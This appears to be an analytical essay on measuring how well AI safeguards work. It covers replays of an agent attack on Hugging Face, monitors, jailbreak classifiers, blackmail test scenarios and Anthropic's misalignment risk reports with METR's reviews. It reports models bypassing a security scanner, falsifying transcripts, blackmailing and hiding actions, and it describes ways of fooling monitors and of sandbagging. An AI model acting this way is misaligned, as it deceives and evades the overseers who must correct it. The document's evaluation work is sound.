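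Anthropic's intrusions would probably not meet the definition, because they caused no known deaths or injuries and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Most of the incidents in METR's catalogue probably wouldn't meet it either, though a few of the more deceptive ones might, depending on how the developer judged the risk.

When an incident qualifies, California asks for its date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't ask which safeguard limited the harm or whether another one failed. A company could include this in its description, but the public probably wouldn't see it, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests and the state publishes only anonymous, combined information.

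New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have covered more near misses, including critical failures of a developer's controls that clearly increased the risk of severe harm. Amendments then brought the law close to California's narrower definition. New York will therefore receive reports of the worst incidents sooner, but its law doesn't require developers to report what stopped them either.

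## Tests that add or remove one AI safeguard

AI developers can put a copy of the same model in the same situation and change one safeguard. This is close to repeating Petrov's shift with a different officer on duty, which nobody can do. Such tests let them answer some counterfactual questions that archives and incident reports leave open.

Developers have two main methods for measuring a safeguard's effect. In an ablation, they remove one component, such as a filter or a batch of training data, and measure how much worse the system behaves. In a replay, they run a recorded incident or its task again under different safeguards to see whether the outcome changes. Both methods need many repetitions, because a model's output is partly random and it may behave well once by chance. If an agent breaks into a server in 10% of runs without a safeguard and in 2% with it, the safeguard's marginal contribution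 in that situation is eight break-ins prevented per 100 runs.

Very effective safeguards take more runs to measure. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without a break-in to show that the rate had fallen below 0.1%.

### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company compared the brief, generic instructions it normally gives research models with the instructions and software from its own products. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the product versions.

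That is a very large effect, but OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and gave neither the starting rate nor the number of runs. In its technical report, OpenAI names the software from ChatGPT in one passage and from Codex, its coding tool, in another, and it doesn't name the model. The model was probably not the research model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated that one after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. A result from a different model would be weaker evidence about how the real attackers would have behaved.

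OpenAI also changed two things at once. Other companies could copy the written instructions with almost no effort, but copying the software would take more work, so it matters which produced most of the effect. Testing each change alone would show this.

Even a true hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, so if each had been a hundred times less likely to misbehave, about 12 would still have done so. A single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. But agents drew each other in, and a dozen might never have formed a group large enough to attack anyone. To find out, OpenAI would have to replay the task with many agents sharing a service, because tests of one agent at a time can't show how agents influence each other. The environment would have to be better isolated than the one the agents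 escaped from in July.

### Whether a flag would have stopped anything

OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer over records of the attack. In OpenAI's products, the reviewer is a second model that checks actions requiring special permission before they are carried out, then blocks them or asks the user. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

But these records show what the agents did when nothing stopped them. In a live run, blocking one action would have changed what the agent did next. It might have given up, in which case one flag would have prevented all the later harm, or it might have looked for another route. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a way around a security scanner after the scanner blocked its attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The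 model said openly that it was bypassing the scanner. The share of recorded actions that a reviewer flags is therefore a poor estimate of the share of harm the reviewer would prevent.

A safeguard that alerts people prevents harm only if they act on the alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to stop the runs. But when an alert reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, they let the run continue.

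OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably help, but the staff in June had correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, and someone who did the same today might still conclude that the alert was false. A drill would provide better evidence than replaying the monitor alone. OpenAI could mix a recorded alert in with the real ones, without warning the responders, and see whether they paused the run.

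The choice of test also favours the safeguards. OpenAI picked this incident because it had gone badly, and while investigating, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the behaviour involved. Any monitor adjusted in this way should do well on the same incident. The agents also wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scoring program, which made them easier to catch, so the result is weak evidence about agents that keep such plans out of their written reasoning. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen. It would also count false alarms on harmless runs, because a monitor that flagged everything would have caught this attack too.

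The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. OpenAI, however, reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. The falsifications the outside investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, so they probably made little difference to the replay. Such falsifications would matter much more in an incident where the agents had perfected the technique.

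### Reruns that go differently

OpenAI had tried a similar replay before the attack came to light. It had paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model repeatedly worked around its restrictions. It then put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. These caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

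According to a footnote, the model would not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not rebuild each situation perfectly. A clean replay therefore does not prove that a safeguard worked. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs in some situation. If a developer picks a run that went wrong and replays it with a useless safeguard, the replay still has a 70% chance of going well. The developer can avoid this error by also replaying the situation without the safeguard or, as OpenAI did, by counting only how much of the misbehaviour that occurred was caught.

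One of the misses shows how much depends on the severity ratings. The model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and never ran. Luck prevented the damage, so rating the incident by its result would be a mistake. OpenAI may still have been right to call it minor, since the damage would have been confined to one part of its research systems.

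### Filters, and attackers who adapt

Developers have tested filters more thoroughly than most other AI safeguards, because they can send the same requests to a model with the filter on and then off. In early 2025 Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. The classifiers are separate models, trained on written rules about forbidden and permitted content, that check users' requests and the main model's answers.

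Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In every 1,000 attempts, the model's own training stopped 140 and the classifiers stopped another 816, or 95% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Because both conditions used the same attempts, the comparison meets Tian and Pearl's requirement for comparable events better than almost any historical record does.

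However, the test measures only what the classifiers contribute on top of the model's training. Dividing the credit between the two with Shapley values would require another test, in which the classifiers protect a model that has not learned to refuse anything.

A filter that rejected every request would stop all attacks, so a filter's drawbacks have to be reported alongside its benefit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the accompanying paper, reports that the system refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power. According to the announcement, people had spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused far too many harmless requests. The later system matched the prototype against machine-written attacks, which is weaker evidence because human attackers learn from their failures.

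A low average success rate can be misleading because a single jailbreak may work on many different requests. Anthropic was most concerned about these universal jailbreaks, and it later wrote that people who took up its challenge to break the system had found one. Once someone shares such a method, the success rate for everyone who uses it could be far above 4.4%. The rule of three is of little use here because it assumes independent trials, and a thousand failed attempts by people who don't know the method don't test what happens when they learn it.

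Adaptation can also make a filter look less valuable than it is. Some people will give up when they learn that a model has a filter, and a test that sends a fixed set of attacks can't measure this deterrent effect.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next generation, which refused only 0.05% of real traffic and held up well in more than 1,700 hours of human attacks. It adds a linear probe, a detector that takes little compute and checks the main model's internal activity for signs of dangerous content, whereas existing filters use only the text. When Anthropic set all the detectors to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, its best probe caught almost as many attacks as a filter built on a small Claude model.

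More importantly for the question of credit, a probe and a text filter made more independent errors than two text filters did. In an invented example, a filter misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. The developer can add either a second text filter, which also misses 100, or a probe, which misses 150:

| Second safeguard | Attacks it misses alone | Attacks that get past both | Extra attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
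| Text filter with similar blind spots | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Probe with independent errors | 150 | 15 | 85 |

A company that tested each safeguard separately would choose the text filter, because it is a better detector than the probe. But the probe is the better one to add. In Anthropic's tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, adding probes to the small filter could make the system more robust than the filter alone, at about a hundredth of the computation. Those tests measured the independence of the two parts only on the attacks they included, and an attacker who studied the combined system might find requests that defeat both.

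### Changing what the model learns

Training is harder to test by ablation than filters and monitors are, because it changes the model itself and the developer has to train a new version for each comparison. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports comparisons of this kind for several types of training data at Anthropic. The comparisons mostly used two older Claude models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so the models could not have read about them.

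The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma in which it can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these cases. Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of it on different material, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

| Extra training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
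|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows deserve equal credit on this test, but not on a broader set of automated audits that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Most of the credit that dilemma training earned on the original test was therefore for improving the test result rather than for making the model safer in general.

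Such training also deprives the developer of a warning, and the score doesn't show this loss. Before the training, a developer could use the blackmail scenario to detect a wider problem. Afterwards, the model passes the scenario but the wider problem remains, so the developer has gained little protection. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so this result adds only weak support to the controlled comparison.

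Kutasov and colleagues also removed individual steps from the process that produced the advice conversations. Without the step in which Claude improved the user's question, misbehaviour was 2%, which was within the margin of error. In the final step, Claude rewrote its answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without it, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Training on advice therefore deserves little credit by itself, because nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

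The main limit is that the audits also cover a finite set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Anthropic later described new failures in simulated workplaces, including agents altering records or hiding changes to code. Those cases involved models from several developers, so they don't show that the training failed, but they do show that the blackmail tests leave much unexamined.

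Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In an invented example, a developer trains one version of a model with cyberattack material and one without it. The first version solves 90% of the tasks in a hacking test and the second solves 80%, while the developer's previous model solved 30%. Leaving the material out doubles the share of tasks the model fails, from 10% to 20%, but undoes only a sixth of its gain over the previous model. The model's remaining hacking ability would probably come from general skill at programming and reasoning, which the developer wants to keep.

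A drop of this size would be more useful if other safeguards were also in place. But if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can run it without the company's filters or monitors and can train it further. The hacking score also wouldn't show how many attacks the removal prevents. A skilled attacker might hardly notice the difference, while a beginner might fail at the one step the model can no longer perform.

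Researchers may eventually be able to make such comparisons without training a second model. Anthropic has described a method that confines knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses to particular modules of a model. Developers can switch these modules on or off, so they could compare the same model with and without the knowledge.

### How much harm there was to prevent

A filter can't prevent more harm than the model would have added without it. Uplift trials estimate how much that is. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able volunteers all end up in one group. For dangerous subjects, researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

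Two biology trials published in 2026 gave very different impressions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the full sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that difference could have been due to chance.

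Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards did little to limit the improvement in accuracy.

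Both results can be true, because laboratory work takes more than knowing what to do. Crediting a filter with preventing a biological attack requires evidence about the whole task, and the laboratory trial comes closer to providing it. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the small effect it found is a poor guide to what a filter on a current model prevents.

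Neither trial isolates the effect of a particular filter. Researchers could do that by comparing volunteers who use the internet alone, an unfiltered model or a filtered one. Suppose that 10% of the first group finish a task, 20% of the second and 12% of the third. The unfiltered model adds ten percentage points, and the filter removes eight of them. This comparison would be more informative than the share of forbidden requests the filter blocks, because people may find the same facts elsewhere or piece them together from answers the filter allows.

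The result depends on the comparison group as well as the filter. If attackers can easily get another model of similar ability, volunteers without the tested model should have that one. Two companies with equally capable, unfiltered models could then each correctly show that adding a filter to its own model would achieve almost nothing, because attackers would use the other company's model. Filters on both models might still prevent a great deal of harm.

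Volunteers also differ from real attackers, who may have months to work, more money and a team. A trial with novices could overstate the uplift for experts, who need less help, or understate it if experts are better at using the model's answers.

### Models that recognise a test

All these designs except the uplift trials assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In Anthropic's original blackmail experiments in 2025, Claude resorted to blackmail 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test and 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real. That gap is too large to ignore, even though Anthropic had not assigned those beliefs at random and a model might call a scenario fake partly because it was already inclined to refuse.

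A test can also overstate how dangerous a model is. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies during hacking tests, they seem to have been more reckless because they believed their surroundings were simulated. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the model thinks is acceptable in a simulation.

This bias can distort a comparison with and without a safeguard in two ways. If the model behaves well in both conditions because it recognises the test, there is little misbehaviour left to prevent and the safeguard looks useless. If the safeguard changes whether the model believes it is being tested, it may get credit for behaviour that results from that belief. For example, the instructions from OpenAI's products could have made ExploitGym look more like work for a real customer. If so, some of the hundredfold improvement might disappear once models had seen the same instructions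 in many tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a kind of replay that is much harder to recognise as a test. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has a new model write another. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but it recognised conventional tests almost every time.

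The method also guards against hindsight. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often the model would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and later compared them with real use. Across this and several earlier models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by about a factor of ten. Developers rarely test claims about safeguards this way. They could replay the same conversations with the safeguard on and off, publish the predicted difference, and then introduce the safeguard for a random half of users.

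Outsiders could do part of this work. OpenAI's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 conversations from a public collection, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. The error with public data would be small enough to check a claimed hundredfold effect on common behaviour, but not a claimed improvement of a third.

Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they acted on have since changed, and repeating their actions on live systems could do harm. OpenAI had another model imitate those systems' responses. At first, an automated judge could easily tell the imitated responses from real ones. After OpenAI gave the imitating model the original record and a copy of the files, the judge did little better than chance.

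OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. To test for such rare failures, developers still have to build artificial situations that provoke them, and these are the situations a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

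## AI risk reports and their outside reviews: which reason carries the conclusion

AI companies can't repeat a catastrophe with and without a safeguard to see whether the safeguard works, so for the worst harms they have to argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic does this in risk reports, where it states how large a given risk from its models is and why. One of these risks is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer would reject. A misaligned model with access to a company's systems might sabotage safety research or copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

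A company can give three reasons for thinking that this won't end in catastrophe:

1. The model couldn't do it, because it lacks the ability.
2. The model wouldn't try, because its training has given it acceptable aims.
3. Someone would catch it in time, because monitors and staff are watching.

If all three reasons are true, each is enough by itself to explain a year without a catastrophe, so such a year can't show which reason deserves the credit.

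### A sensitivity check

One way to find out how much depends on each reason is to withdraw them one at a time and see how far the conclusion moves. In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would attempt something catastrophic in the coming year. If the model tried, there is a 2% chance that it would be able to succeed with nobody interfering. If it could succeed, there is a 20% chance that nobody would stop it in time. The risk is:

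0.10 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

| Assumption | Would try | Could succeed | Nobody stops it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three reasons hold | 10% | 2% | 20% | 0.04% |
| No credit for limited ability | 10% | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| No credit for good aims | 100% | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| No credit for monitoring | 10% | 2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| A more capable model | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| A more capable model that also evades monitors | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% |

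The conclusion here depends most on the model's limited ability. Without that reason, the risk is 50 times as high, compared with ten times without good aims and five times without monitoring. Giving a reason no credit is harsh, since a lack of evidence that a model is harmless isn't evidence that it is hostile. But doing so treats the three reasons alike and shows which one would raise the risk most if the company were wrong about it.

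Limited ability is also the reason most certain to stop applying, because AI companies are working hard to make their models more capable. In the fifth row, the company's training and monitoring are as good as before, yet the risk is 25 times higher. To bring it back to 0.04%, the company would need monitors that miss only 0.8% of attempts instead of 20%.

The last row is worse because the reasons aren't independent. A model that is good enough at computer security to cause a catastrophe may also be good enough to get past the monitors. Greater ability can therefore make the reasons fail together, and a company that updates only the middle figure will underestimate the change.

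### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first report of this kind as a pilot in October 2025, mainly about Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, summarise the conclusion as a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Three general claims supported it:

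- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Two of the three reasons are about the model's ability. The second also supports the case for monitoring, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only if the model can't hide that reasoning. Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" about the model's goals and that it couldn't carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these general points were enough, so they also examined nine specific routes to catastrophe and the safeguards on each.

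In February 2026 Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible". Two months later it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but slightly higher than before. Anthropic had seen the new model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had occasionally tried to hide what they were doing.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, has a different structure, with eight main claims. The first is now that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act against their developer without leaving signs. None of the eight is that the models are unreliable at complex work, which would have been hard to maintain because the company's staff were relying heavily on an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, to write software and produce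 training data. Anthropic had narrowed its "it couldn't" argument to "it couldn't do it secretly".

The next three claims are about the models' aims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour across many situations. It is less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Two further claims are about catching and limiting the harm. Anthropic thinks this is likely for misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" for widespread misalignment it has missed. In that last case, which is the worst, the conclusion depends much more on the evidence about aims than on monitoring.

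The evidence about aims depends on the first claim, since finding no sign of bad aims is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would also fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. He thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but points out that it rests on tests, and a model with such capabilities could hide them during testing.

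Monitoring has a similar weakness. According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's automatic monitors checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions models take through the company's most common coding tools. A second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two sets of tests it also discarded most of the real problems. After this stage, researchers read about 50 records a week. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off.

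Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, and their guesses didn't include these. That is mildly reassuring, but a model might also leave out a weakness in order to exploit it. In outside testing described in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

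The August report raised the rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic thought its eight claims still supported the old rating, but its uncertainty had increased, so it wrote that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low".

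That explanation does not involve the models becoming more capable. The incidents weakened the other two reasons, because the models had behaved recklessly and Anthropic had not noticed at the time. One of the intrusions happened in January, before the company rated the risk very low in February. The company was therefore too confident in its earlier rating, and the new one is better read as a correction than as a sign that the danger grew over those six months.

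Another disclosure in the August report shows how easily a company can credit a safeguard that isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, and that Anthropic also revised its February safety verdict. No disaster followed, so no one could have told from the outcome that the filters were off.

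### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed at least five of Anthropic's arguments. It accepted the conclusion every time and found fault with the reasons every time:

| Anthropic's argument | Rating METR accepted | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Very low | A model might have bad aims without writing them down |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low, not negligible | The alignment tests might miss some behaviour |
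| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | The evidence was inadequate |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | The conclusion depended mainly on limited ability |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | The models might have passed a warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) fully agreed with the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would never appear in its written thoughts. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. METR also disputed Anthropic's view that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak. A misaligned model might do so to avoid attention while it waited for a better opportunity. The evidence that the model was unable to do harm would then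 depend on the evidence that it wouldn't try.

METR recommended that Anthropic do what amounts to a sensitivity check by identifying the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, though not with every concern. Anthropic's later admission about covert capabilities partly meets the request, but the company hasn't attached figures to its claims or shown how the rating would change without each of them.

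In March 2026 METR agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6, but wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR worried that the model might recognise tests, and had seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. A few weeks without a major incident are decent evidence against frequent, open misbehaviour but poor evidence against careful sabotage, which would produce no incident until much later.

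The May review dealt with a different danger, that AI could automate research and development and make progress too fast to control. METR agreed with the "very low" rating but concluded that the evidence Anthropic gave did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answers, and had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It agreed because later tests had shown that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field.

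A lack of visible signs is more useful evidence here than it was for sabotage, since an automated field of research would be hard to overlook. METR avoided outcome bias by judging the argument separately from its conclusion.

### The October review

The clearest disagreement about reasons came on 20 October 2026, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

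Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This judgement relied on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check it. It is still fairly credible, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it and did neither. Anthropic sent feedback before publication, and the reviewers made minor changes but kept all their conclusions.

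METR described the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. When the reviewers and Anthropic both call the risk low, their conclusions are not independent, because both rely on Anthropic's evidence. An error or omission in that evidence could mislead both.

It is getting harder to check whether a model's limited ability deserves the credit for safety. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had offered the reassurance that Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes. The tasks and standards differ,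 but the limits people cite have clearly moved a long way.

By the time METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, its main sources included benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic. Outsiders can show that a model is weak by watching it fail their tests, but once it passes the hardest ones, they need the developer's help to say what it still can't do.

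### The warning threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution. It regards this as an early warning, not the danger itself. In August it said it had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was less confident about this than before. One of Anthropic's internal tests measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that its researchers had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff.

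METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

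Readers can't check most of the basis for this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a reasonable motive, since speeding up competitors would add to the risk METR was measuring. But a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the cuts. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and how much METR's findings depended on it.

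Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement brought the two verdicts closer but did not resolve the disagreement about the July models.

### An argument from inability alone

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler kind of argument. They designed 16 tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and to understand its own situation, both of which it would need in order to deceive its developer and cause severe harm. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of such harm. The models they tested showed no worrying level of either ability.

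This argument gives no credit to good aims or monitoring, so a sensitivity check is quick. If the model no longer has the inability, nothing else supports the conclusion. That makes the argument more fragile than Anthropic's, whose eight claims offer more protection if one of them is wrong. But it is much easier to tell when this argument stops applying than when Anthropic's does, because it clearly fails once a model passes the tests. Both arguments are vulnerable to a model that fails tests on purpose.

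METR's study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 suggests that the models' limited ability was important at companies besides Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says the study concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations of their own. The models were still very bad at key steps, which prevented meaningful damage for the time being. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no company's public safety claims adequately covered all the important questions about losing control of AI.

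### Incentives, and what a shared verdict is worth

Anthropic benefits from a low rating, because a high one would make it harder to justify releasing its models or using them internally. The company also writes its own standards, and it changed two of its risk thresholds between the February and August reports. Mowshowitz notes that "low" and "very low" have no strict definition, and he is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". But Anthropic raised its own rating and disclosed embarrassing failures that outsiders might never have discovered. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first and now thinks they reveal a lot.

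Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, attributes the problem more to competition than to any one company's character. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that the consequences of falling behind push every leading developer to spend too little on safety. He also says Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly because of luck.

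The reviewers have incentives too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR wasn't paid to assess Mythos 5.1, which removes one pressure, but it still needs access from Anthropic, and Anthropic could edit the summary of that assessment before METR approved it.

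METR has accepted Anthropic's ratings but repeatedly refused to accept its reasons, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were simply being friendly. But criticizing a company's argument harms the company much less than finding that its models are too dangerous to use. Gyges is right that such a finding is the real test of a reviewer. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing one, so METR's record of agreement is weaker evidence than five separate endorsements would normally be.

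The criticisms of the reasons are the most informative part of these reviews, because two people who both call a risk low can expect very different things from the next model. If good aims and reliable monitoring keep the risk low, a more capable model with the same training and monitoring might be nearly as safe. If the risk is low mainly because the current model's abilities are limited, as Jurkovic and colleagues believe, that more capable model could be far more dangerous even though nobody had weakened a safeguard. Anthropic's position lies somewhere between the two, because its first claim is also about something its models can't do.

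The disagreement also affects where a company should spend its money. A company that credits its monitoring for a safe year may see little need to improve it, just before the next model's safety depends on it for the first time. Anthropic and its reviewers could reduce this danger by stating, with each rating, which test result would mean that the model's limited ability no longer counts as a reason for low risk. They would also state in advance how few attempts the monitors would then have to miss for the risk to stay low.
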